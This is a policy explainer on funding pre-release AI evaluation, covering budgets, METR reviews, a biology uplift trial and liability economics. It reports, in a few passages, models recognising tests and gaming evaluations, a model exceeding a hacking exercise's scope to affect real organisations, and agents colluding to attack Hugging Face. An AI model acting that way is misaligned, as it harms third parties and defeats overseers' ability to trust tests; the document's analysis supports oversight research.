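# Who should pay to answer open scientific questions in AI review before release

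## What is still unknown when an AI model is reviewed, and what has to be paid for?

Pre-deployment review means examining an AI model's risks before its release. The developer tests its own model and may also give access to a government body or an independent evaluator, an organisation outside both the developer and the government that tests models or audits a developer's safety claims. In Britain the government body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the most capable ("frontier") models and funds research. In the United States it is CAISSI, a testing centre in the Commerce Department that was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025 and then CAISI until autumn 2026. METR, a non-profit research group, is an independent evaluator that has reviewed several models and risk reports from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

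Reviewers look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems, helping someone make a biological weapon, or carrying out AI research without people. They also look for dangerous tendencies, such as acting against the wishes of those who run the model. An outside reviewer often has little time to do this. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 to assess its ability to do AI research. Anthropic also supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one member of staff. METR ran a small number of its own tests to complement this material.

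After the review, it is usually the developer who decides whether to release the model as planned, add safeguards, restrict it to certain users or hold it back. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary US framework for evaluating frontier models and getting early access to them. A few jurisdictions have begun to require some risk management practices by law.

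This testing costs money, and so does the research needed to establish what the results mean. That research is far from finished. Developers, the bodies that review their models, or the public could pay for it.

### Four open questions

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of the evidence. More than 100 experts helped to prepare it, and it covers work published before December 2025. It describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. Several kinds of ignorance contribute to that gap, and each needs different research.

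Reviewers may not know whether testers have found everything a model can do. Solving a task shows only a minimum level of ability, and failing one may only mean that the testers gave the model poor tools or too little time. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated before, and METR could not set the limit. To do so by testing alone, it would have had to develop more hard tasks. It relied instead on the trend in earlier models and a little information from Anthropic, and judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests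 for automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

A second uncertainty is whether a model that behaves well in a test would also do so in real use, since it may recognise the test. If a model working as an assistant in a mock company finds a way to copy confidential files and leaves them alone, that is much weaker evidence of how it would act in a real company if invented names and overly tidy folders gave the test away. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.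 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common, and its models' covert abilities stronger, than the company believes. Training adds to the uncertainty. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

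Reviewers also don't know how much harm in use to expect from a given test score. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Attackers could use that ability to break in, and defenders could use it to make repairs first. Bengio and colleagues call it uncertain which side will gain more. They also find that benchmark results often seem to overstate a model's practical usefulness, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. One aim of METR (2025) was to better understand how benchmark scores relate to real-world capabilities, but the benchmarks themselves are in dispute. In January 2026, Nathan Witkin argued in the newsletter Transformer that METR's own benchmark, by then a bellwether of AI progress, was not designed well enough for that role.

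The last question is how much a model helps an unskilled person do something dangerous. A model may answer expert questions about viruses perfectly and still be little help to a beginner who cannot keep a cell culture alive. The direct way to find out is an uplift trial, in which researchers give one group of novices the model and another group only ordinary sources such as a search engine. Both groups attempt the same harmless laboratory task, which resembles a step in the dangerous one, and the difference in how far they get is the model's "uplift". Such trials need laboratories, volunteers and weeks of work, and the result applies to the model tested, which a better one may soon replace.

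Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It also remains hard to assess how much the difficulty of getting materials and equipment still holds back a would-be attacker. More recent signs point towards real uplift. AISI's first report on frontier AI trends, which Transformer covered in December 2025, found that AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of "concerning results in bio uplift trials" in a reply reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

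### METR's review of October 2026

One of the main sections of Anthropic's 186-page August report covers misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company argued that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is low, that severe misalignment it has missed is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably catch much of what remained. It rated the overall risk as low, up from "very low" in the previous report.

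Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic had the level of risk right. They based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that the methods in use would detect a higher risk. Some examples left out of the public version also gave them a lower opinion of Anthropic's monitoring than the public evidence alone would have.

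How much a clean test result should reassure a reviewer depends on how often the tests catch dangerous models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer initially puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 10%, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests catch nine in ten dangerous models, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1%. If they catch only two in ten, it lowers the chance only to about 8%. A reviewer who does not know the detection rate cannot tell which figure applies, and running the same tests again will not reveal it. Someone has to study the tests themselves, for example by planting a known fault in a model and seeing whether the testers find it.

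Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but redacted nothing.

A low risk rating based on a model's limited capabilities holds only while those capabilities stay limited. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had relied partly on the same reason a year earlier, for much weaker models. By November 2026, the safety margin looked smaller in a related area, automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on far more access to Anthropic's private data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated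 research. If limited capabilities can no longer support a low rating, it will have to rest on the other parts of the argument, where METR found the evidence weakest.

### Four kinds of cost

The most visible cost is for model-specific tests, which are run on one model to inform a decision about that model. This includes at least the cost of running METR's 38 tasks for Mythos 5. The cost recurs with every new model, since a result for one version is only limited evidence about the next. METR (2026) would prefer to assess a whole company at regular intervals, which it considers much more promising for misalignment than the current standard of assessing a single model at public release. That would change when the costs arise, but somebody would still have to do the testing.

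Evaluation science is research on how to test AI models and what the results mean, and it applies to more than one model. It includes working out how to tell whether a model has recognised a test and measuring how often a test misses a fault. It can overlap with testing a specific model. If METR builds harder tasks because the old ones are too easy for Mythos 5, the tasks will first be used to test that model, but they will also serve for later models until they become too easy for those as well. Who should pay depends on who else can use the result. Cotra writes that researchers at AI companies read their competitors' papers and risk reports to see how they handle practical problems such as monitoring. The benefit that others get from research they did not pay for is called a spillover, and the larger it is, the less of the value returns to whoever paid.

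Reviewers also need their own staff and computing for any model they review. Someone has to read the 186 pages and know enough to question them. Someone also has to build a safe test environment, because a model can affect the world outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI set Mythos 5 on a simulated network, with internet access switched on and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default. In other industries, regulated companies often pay towards such running costs through user fees, which fund the agency that reviews their products.

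The fourth cost is the loss or harm that can result from delaying or releasing a model while a question about it is unanswered, and no testing budget includes it. If the developer delays the model, it loses sales and the public goes without any good the model would have done. Amodei lists the delay of an earlier Mythos model among the steps that were commercially costly to Anthropic. If the developer releases the model and it turns out to be dangerous, much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. The default rule determines which of these outcomes is possible, because it sets whether a model is released, delayed or given a limited release until the question is answered. The rule also affects how much testing gets done. A developer that bears only a small part of the possible harm may under-test, that is, do less testing than would be worthwhile if harm to everyone were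 counted.

### Proving is not the same as paying

The burden of proof is the duty to show that a model is safe enough, or that it is not. Whoever has this duty often pays for the evidence too, but not always. Anthropic, for example, had chosen to argue publicly that the risk from its models was low, but METR assessed Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic provided access to the model and some staff time, and METR, which raises money from donors, paid for its own work.

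Outside evidence can support a developer's conclusion even when the developer's own evidence is too weak. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and found that it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Although Anthropic had the burden of proof, METR agreed in the end because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including the results of METR's own evaluations.

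A law can therefore assign the two duties separately. It could require developers to prove that their models are safe while taxpayers fund the evaluation science needed for that proof. Or it could require a government agency to prove that a model is dangerous and charge developers for the agency's work. Developers could also pay into a pooled fund, spent by a body that none of them controls, while each still has to prove that its own model is safe.

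## Who pays for this work now?

Taxpayers, developers and donors each pay for part of this work. Public budgets are the easiest to trace. CAISI gets $10 million a year, and members of Congress have proposed giving it two to ten times as much.

### Public money in the United States

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, and in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The spending agreement, which Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes, gave the centre "up to" $10 million for AI research, standards and testing. It also set a minimum of $55 million for AI research and measurement science at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent institute. The NIST money is closer to a budget for evaluation science, but it covers AI in general,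 not only frontier models. The centre's share may come out of NIST's, so the two sums should not be added.

CAISI's budget has to cover tests of particular models, research into better tests, and the staff and computers for both. Staffing is especially difficult. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing that people with the skills to test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He agreed that the centre needed more resources but did not name a figure.

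H.R. 9363 would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reported that the House Science Committee advanced the bill unanimously. The bill's sponsor nevertheless thought the sum too small. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. At the hearing with Kratsios a month later, Obernolte again said the centre needed close to $100 million. The committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat also favoured a higher figure. The right budget depends on how much of the work Congress wants the centre to do, because checking developers' reports costs much less than building difficult new tests or running trials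 with human volunteers.

A broader House bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give the centre $300 million over fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Obernolte, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, proposed the same $100 million a year in his withdrawn amendment. Under the bill, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to check that they follow their own safety frameworks and that those frameworks are adequate. The developers would presumably pay its fees, while taxpayers paid CAISSI to certify the verifiers and receive their audits. California's legislature has also passed a certification bill, SB 813, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the California State Senate's website. The House bill would also have NIST and the Energy Department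 set up AI security testbeds with federal laboratories and private partners. The testbeds could serve many models, so part of the spending on them would go towards evaluation science.

Neither bill would by itself fund CAISSI, because an authorisation only sets how much Congress may give a programme, and a separate appropriations act provides the money. The House Appropriations Committee approved its fiscal 2027 bill for the Commerce Department and several other agencies by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its own spending bills on 12 November. The Senate's version for these agencies would provide $81.1 billion in discretionary funding (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). CAISSI's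 present $10 million would be about 1/8,000 of that.

Legislation on AI has moved slowly. In mid-September, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats had asked the Speaker to delay a recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again. On 8 November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, still put CAISSI's allocation at $10 million a year. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, so for now other testers can learn little from any evaluation science its budget pays for.

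### Executive Order 14409

Some federal testing takes place outside CAISSI. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, put the Treasury and security agencies in charge of a programme to test the hacking abilities of frontier models. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it.

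The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order does not require a licence or permit to release a model. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had finished the framework on time.

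The order does not specify who pays for the tests. The only expense it assigns to a named department is the cost of publishing the order, which the Department of War pays. Agencies must carry out the rest "subject to the availability of appropriations", which means the order provides no new money. The tests therefore compete for funding with everything else in those agencies' budgets. Participating developers presumably pay for their own staff time and for supplying the model.

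One proposal would add an outside check at public expense. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA both sets the standard and judges which models meet it. It suggests that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. Their agreements with the government restrict other work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The federation accepts that this would take extra time and resources, but considers it manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff.

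Even a voluntary review can be very expensive for a developer if it delays a release. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the arrangement has worked as "a licensing system in disguise". After Anthropic decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found the rule so hard to enforce that it shut the models down, and Fable stayed offline for weeks. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request.

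The export controls were not part of the order's testing framework, so they are weak evidence of what the tests cost. But they do show who bears the losses when the government holds up a model. Anthropic lost weeks of sales, and businesses that had built on its models lost the use of them, while no agency had to count those losses in its budget.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain spends far more on its testing body, AISI. CAISSI's $10 million is about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to ABC News, which implies roughly $80 million a year for AISI. This money covers research, staff, computing and tests of individual models, such as the hacking exercise with Mythos 5. Much of the benefit goes abroad. If AISI finds a fault in an American model before release, users everywhere gain, although only British taxpayers paid for AISI's work.

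European Union rules put some of the cost on developers. The EU's AI Act has a Code of Practice that sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply. Under the Code, developers whose models could pose "systemic risks", meaning harm on a large scale, need to give outside evaluators free access for testing. Kahn (2026) notes in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that the Act does not explicitly call for audits of how developers evaluate their models.

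Free access saves an evaluator a large expense, since testing a model may mean running it many thousands of times. The evaluator still needs money from a donor, a government grant, a developer's fee or some other source to pay the people who design the tests and interpret the results. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules for these models, reviews models itself at public expense.

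### Developers and donors

Developers pay for the tests they run on their own models, such as the 212 benchmarks whose results Anthropic gave METR for its review of Mythos 5.1. They also give outside evaluators in-kind support. The clearest example with a stated price comes from an inquiry into an incident rather than a review before release.

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation in which each AI agent was meant to work alone. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. OpenAI then let two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate at its offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted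 free credits for running its experiments on AI models. METR estimates it used roughly $400,000 worth. Refusing payment and accepting credits are both its standard policy.

Most of the work was reading. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of agents at work and more than 70,000 messages and files. The three of them didn't have time to read it all, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. According to the article on the California State Senate website, they used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

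Providing the credits may have cost OpenAI less than $400,000, since a developer's prices need not match its computing costs. An evaluator without free credits would have had to pay the full $400,000, equal to 4% of CAISSI's annual budget, for the computing for a single inquiry. METR's donors had to cover the salaries.

Donors also fund work on standards for auditing. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier developers. By then it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff and two years of operations. According to Kahn, its funders include the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, the former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston, and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialised insurer. Current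 and former employees of frontier developers have also given money, though no executives have. AVERI intends to research how others should carry out audits, not to do them itself, so someone else will have to pay for tests of specific models.

AVERI's goal works out at about $460,000 per staff member per year, including all running costs. At that rate, CAISSI's $10 million budget would support about 22 people. This estimate is rough because government salaries are lower than private-sector ones, and a testing centre has computing bills that a think tank does not.

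### The Active Site trial

In summer 2025 Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial so far of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. Donors and an industry body shared the cost. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI models that score highly on biology benchmarks also help beginners in practice. Earlier public studies had mostly tested planning on paper, and the few laboratory studies were short or had at most ten participants.

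The team recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that stood in for steps in producing a virus, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The materials were not dangerous. The team registered its plan in advance, and those judging the results did not know which group each participant was in.

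Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which is no meaningful difference. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. People with AI help also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish. In an analysis they added after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI help made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

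The trial therefore gives some evidence against very large uplift from the models of mid-2025, but it cannot rule out moderate uplift. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard approximation, raising that chance to 80% would take about 300 people in each group, or four times the sample.

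There are other reasons not to treat the result as an upper limit on the risk. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More practised users might have got more help from the same models. But the team supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, so success in the trial would not have shown that a novice could complete a whole project alone.

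The available models also changed during the trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end, and to Claude Opus 4.1 with four days to go. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and they warn against using the findings to estimate the worst case for frontier models. The money therefore paid for a result specific to the models tested and for longer-lasting evaluation science that later trials can use, including the finding that counting intermediate steps can reveal effects that a simple pass or fail would miss.

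Grants for the trial came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers that is also behind the AI Safety Fund; Sentinel Bio, which funds work against biological threats; and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the trial's advisory board, which advised on the design and authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design or how the team carried it out. Staff from six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also helped with the design and operations.

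The main article does not give the size of the grants or the total cost, but participants' hours allow a rough estimate of their wages. They were paid hourly and attended 37 sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours in total. At an assumed $20 an hour, their wages would have been about $450,000, not counting any bonuses or the cost of staff, laboratory space and materials. A trial four times as large would need nearly $2 million for wages alone, close to a fifth of what CAISSI receives in a year.

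### Payers, sums and purposes

| Payer | Sum | What it pays for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US taxpayers, through CAISSI | Up to $10 million a year | Model-specific tests, evaluation science, reviewers' staff and computing | Federal Budget IQ |
| US taxpayers, through NIST | At least $55 million in fiscal 2026 | AI research and measurement science | Federal Budget IQ |
| US taxpayers, through H.R. 9363 (proposed) | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 | CAISSI | Roll Call |
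| US taxpayers, through the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (proposed) | $300 million over fiscal 2027–2029 | CAISSI, including certification of outside verifiers | Cybersecurity Dive |
| US taxpayers, through the NSA and other agencies | Not stated in the order | Classified tests of hacking abilities | Federal Register |
| UK taxpayers, through AISI | About $80 million a year, inferred from CAISSI's budget | Model-specific tests, evaluation science, reviewers' staff and computing | ABC News |
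| Developers covered by the EU Code of Practice | In kind | Free model access for outside evaluators | Kahn |
| OpenAI | About $400,000 in credits | Computing for METR's inquiry into OpenAI's agents | METR |
| AVERI's donors | $7.5 million raised towards $13 million | Research and policy work on auditing | Kahn |
| Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation | Not stated in the main article | The Active Site trial | Hong and colleagues |

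## Would developers pay enough if the choice were theirs?

Developers already pay for some of this work, though no law forces them to. They test their own models, and through the Frontier Model Forum they helped to fund the Active Site trial. Economists still expect firms to test too little when the choice is theirs, for two reasons. First, a firm that pays for research gets only part of the benefit, and the rest spills over to others. Second, knowing about a hazard can leave a firm worse off than not knowing. Sharing the cost of research can make up for the first problem but not the second, because a developer that would rather not know will turn down even a free test.

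### Research that others can use

Suppose it would cost $40 million to develop a reliable way to tell whether a model has recognised a test. (The figures here are invented.) The method would be worth $15 million to each of four developers, who could then trust their own results more, and $100 million to the public, who would suffer fewer accidents.

No developer will fund the method alone, because that would mean spending $40 million to gain $15 million. Together, the four developers would gain $60 million, so each could pay $10 million and come out $5 million ahead. Society as a whole would get $160 million of benefits for the same $40 million.

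Getting all four developers to pay is harder than it appears from the sums, because each would rather let the other three pay. If three went ahead without the fourth, each would pay about $13.3 million and still gain a little, while the fourth would get the full $15 million benefit for nothing. If two stayed out, the project would collapse because the others would have to pay $20 million each. The developers therefore need a binding formula for sharing costs. Even with one, they would not pay more than their combined benefit of $60 million. Had the method cost $80 million, they would have refused to fund it, although society would still have gained $80 million.

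A developer could instead pay for a method and keep it secret. That makes sense only if the method gives it a large enough advantage over its rivals, for example because customers pay more for better-tested models. Secrecy is also wasteful, since each rival has to develop the method again. Outside reviewers also can't check results from a method they have never seen.

Spillover to other developers is mainly a problem for evaluation science, because one model's test score is of little use to rival developers. A purely self-interested developer will therefore be more willing to test its models than to study how well the tests work.

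### Knowledge that costs its owner money

A developer may have reason to avoid testing its own model even if no rival would benefit from the result. In another invented example, a model ready for release has a 10% chance of containing a serious hazard. A perfect test costs $2 million. If the test finds the hazard, the developer has to fix it, and the delay costs $100 million. Releasing the model with the hazard would cause $500 million of harm, of which the developer would bear 10%, or $50 million, through lawsuits and lost business.

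Without the test, the developer expects to lose 10% of $50 million, or $5 million. With the test, it expects to lose the $2 million fee plus 10% of $100 million, or $12 million in total. The developer therefore does not test, although testing would save society $38 million.

| What the developer does | Expected cost to the developer | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Releases without testing | $5 million | $50 million |
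| Tests, and fixes any hazard it finds | $12 million | $12 million |
| Tests, but releases anyway | $7 million | $52 million |

The table leaves out what the public loses while waiting for a delayed model. The test is still worthwhile for society unless that loss exceeds $380 million.

Making the test free would not change the developer's choice. The developer would still expect to lose $10 million if it tested and $5 million if it released the model untested, so it would pay up to $5 million to avoid learning the result. It would choose to test if it bore more than 24% of the harm, because releasing the model untested would then cost it more than $12 million on average. If somebody else paid for the test, that threshold would fall only to 20%. A subsidy for testing would therefore make a difference only to a developer that bears between 20% and 24% of the harm.

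The $12 million figure applies only if a developer must fix any hazard it finds, perhaps because a court would punish it for going ahead or its own staff would object. If it were free to ignore the result, testing would cost it $7 million, which is still more than $5 million. The cost of the fix matters too. If a $20 million safeguard could remove the hazard without delaying the release, testing would cost the developer $4 million on average, and it would choose to test even if it bore only 10% of the harm.

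A default rule could also give developers enough reason to pay. If a developer could not release a model before testing it, skipping the tests would cost the developer all of the model's sales.

### How liability changes the choice

Lawsuits can make a developer pay for more of the harm it causes. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) surveys the two basic rules. Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident always pays for the harm. Under the negligence rule, the injurer pays only if it took less care than the courts require. Negligence is the usual rule, and strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

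Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, asked whether these rules lead people to find out how dangerous their activities are. According to the summary in Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014), strict liability leads them to obtain the right amount of information. Let *x* be what a firm spends on precautions, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, and *h* the harm an accident would do. The total expected cost is *x + p(x)h*. A firm that doesn't know whether *h* is large or small has to choose one level of precaution for both cases, which will be too low if the product is dangerous and too high if it is safe. Information lets the firm match its spending to the danger. Under strict liability the firm pays for both the precautions and the harm, so it saves whatever the information saves society.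 The developer in the example would bear all of the $500 million and expect to lose $50 million without the test, so it would gladly pay for the test.

The effect of a negligence rule depends on its details. Shavell considered some versions in which liability depends only on how much care the injurer took, and others in which it also depends on whether the injurer tried to learn about the risk. That difference could be decisive for AI. A developer that never looked for a hazard faces little liability if a court asks only whether it acted reasonably given what it knew, but it cannot use its ignorance as a defence if the court can treat the failure to look as negligent.

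Even strict liability has limited use when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. A developer with $100 million to lose could bear at most 20% of the harm in the example, which is too little to persuade it to test. The leading developers are far richer, but an engineered pandemic could do more damage than any company could pay for.

A firm that does not know its own risk can buy insurance at an average price. If it investigates, its premium may turn out to be much higher or lower, and a cautious firm dislikes that gamble. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a firm with access to insurance may prefer not to know its risk, even when the information is free, under either of the two liability rules.

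### When firms must publish what they find

Governments could require developers to disclose all their test results, but that may lead developers to test less. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) demonstrate this in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* with a model of firms that can pay to learn how harmful their products are. Each firm sells a different product, so the analysis excludes spillovers between firms. Customers know the range of possible harms but cannot see whether a particular firm has investigated.

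If disclosure is voluntary, a firm announces good news and keeps quiet about bad. Customers become suspicious of silence and buy less, but only somewhat less, because a silent firm may simply not have looked. If disclosure is mandatory, a firm that looks has to announce the result either way. The information is then worth

E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*])

to the firm, where *h* is the harm, π is the firm's profit and E is an average over the possible harms. The first term is the firm's average profit when customers know the harm, and the second is its profit when they assume the average harm. The difference is positive, so some firms will still investigate, but fewer than when they could bury a bad result.

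Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure reveals bad news that firms would otherwise hide, but voluntary disclosure leads more firms to investigate, so customers learn of more products that turn out to be safe. Under strict liability the choice makes no difference, because customers know they will be compensated and don't need to worry about the risk.

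If regulators could control how much firms investigate, mandatory disclosure would no longer reduce testing and would be the better rule. Regulators have managed this only in part. Polinsky and Shavell mention US rules that required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers to test against a flame for 30 minutes but not for longer. A law that listed particular AI benchmarks would have similar gaps and would soon need updating as models improved.

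Polinsky and Shavell's model applies only partly to AI, because it assumes that the harm falls on customers. If a coding assistant also helps a stranger write malware, a company that buys the assistant has no selfish reason to pay less for it. The developer would lose few sales over bad news about such risks, though it might still face lawsuits, new regulation or public anger. Developers would have less to fear from publishing test results than the firms in the model do, but also less to gain from good results.

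### Chosen ignorance about toxic products

When the legal scholar Wagner examined American law on toxic products in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), more than 80% of the chemicals on the market had no toxicity research available. Wagner partly blamed the courts. People who believed that a product had made them ill needed scientific research showing that it caused their illness before they could file a complaint. The manufacturer was better placed to do this research but had good reason not to. It could generally avoid liability by doing none, because neither the victims nor the government were likely to do the work themselves. Any long-term risk it found would become evidence for the lawyers suing it, and even an exemplary testing programme did not reliably protect it in court.

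In the same year, the Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) reported, based on a random sample, that the most basic safety facts were missing for most of the important chemicals in American commerce. These gaps fit Wagner's explanation, but they don't show why nobody tested the chemicals. Some manufacturers may have feared lawsuits, while others may have wanted to avoid the expense, or to avoid doing research that would also benefit competitors selling the same chemical.

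Regulation, like lawsuits, can discourage firms from studying the harm they might do. Wagner (2004) argued that existing laws failed to make firms assess this harm and penalised those that did by regulating them further. Wagner also argued that firms would spend money on discrediting public research into their products when the stakes were high. AI developers could learn a similar lesson from Anthropic, which drew attention to the dangerous abilities of its Mythos models and later lost weeks of sales because of export controls, though the government might have imposed the controls anyway.

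How well this reasoning applies to AI depends on the kind of harm. Wagner noted that proving a cause is much easier when harm appears immediately or has a distinctive form. Victims may notice a hacking attack by an AI agent at once, and the attack may leave records that lead back to the model. If someone used a chatbot while making a biological weapon, it would be much harder to show that they could not have made it with just a search engine and YouTube. A developer therefore has more reason to stay ignorant about biological uplift than about hacking.

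Wagner also separated "preventable" uncertainty, which persists because nobody has paid for the research, from questions that no feasible experiment can answer. Showing with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million would take about six million rodents, half of them fed the chemical. Some questions about AI may be just as impractical to answer by experiment. Researchers can measure how often a test misses a planted fault, but no affordable number of trials will directly establish that a model would cause a catastrophe less than once in a billion uses. Requiring developers to pay for research on such a question would not answer it.

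Wagner objected that courts placed the whole burden of researching preventable uncertainty on the victim. Wagner's *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022) goes further and proposes liability rules that would make corporations investigate widespread harms they may be causing but have chosen not to study. It builds on legal scholar Alexandra Lahav's idea of a "knowledge remedy".

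### Limited release under a regulator

A developer may also skip a test because it believes its AI is safe. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles build an economic model of AI regulation around this kind of optimism in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In their model, a single developer sells an AI over two periods, and users will pay up to the value they get from it, minus any harm they expect it to do to them. The AI also harms other people in proportion to the number of users, but nobody knows by how much. The developer bears little or none of this harm to others and expects it to be smaller than the regulator does.

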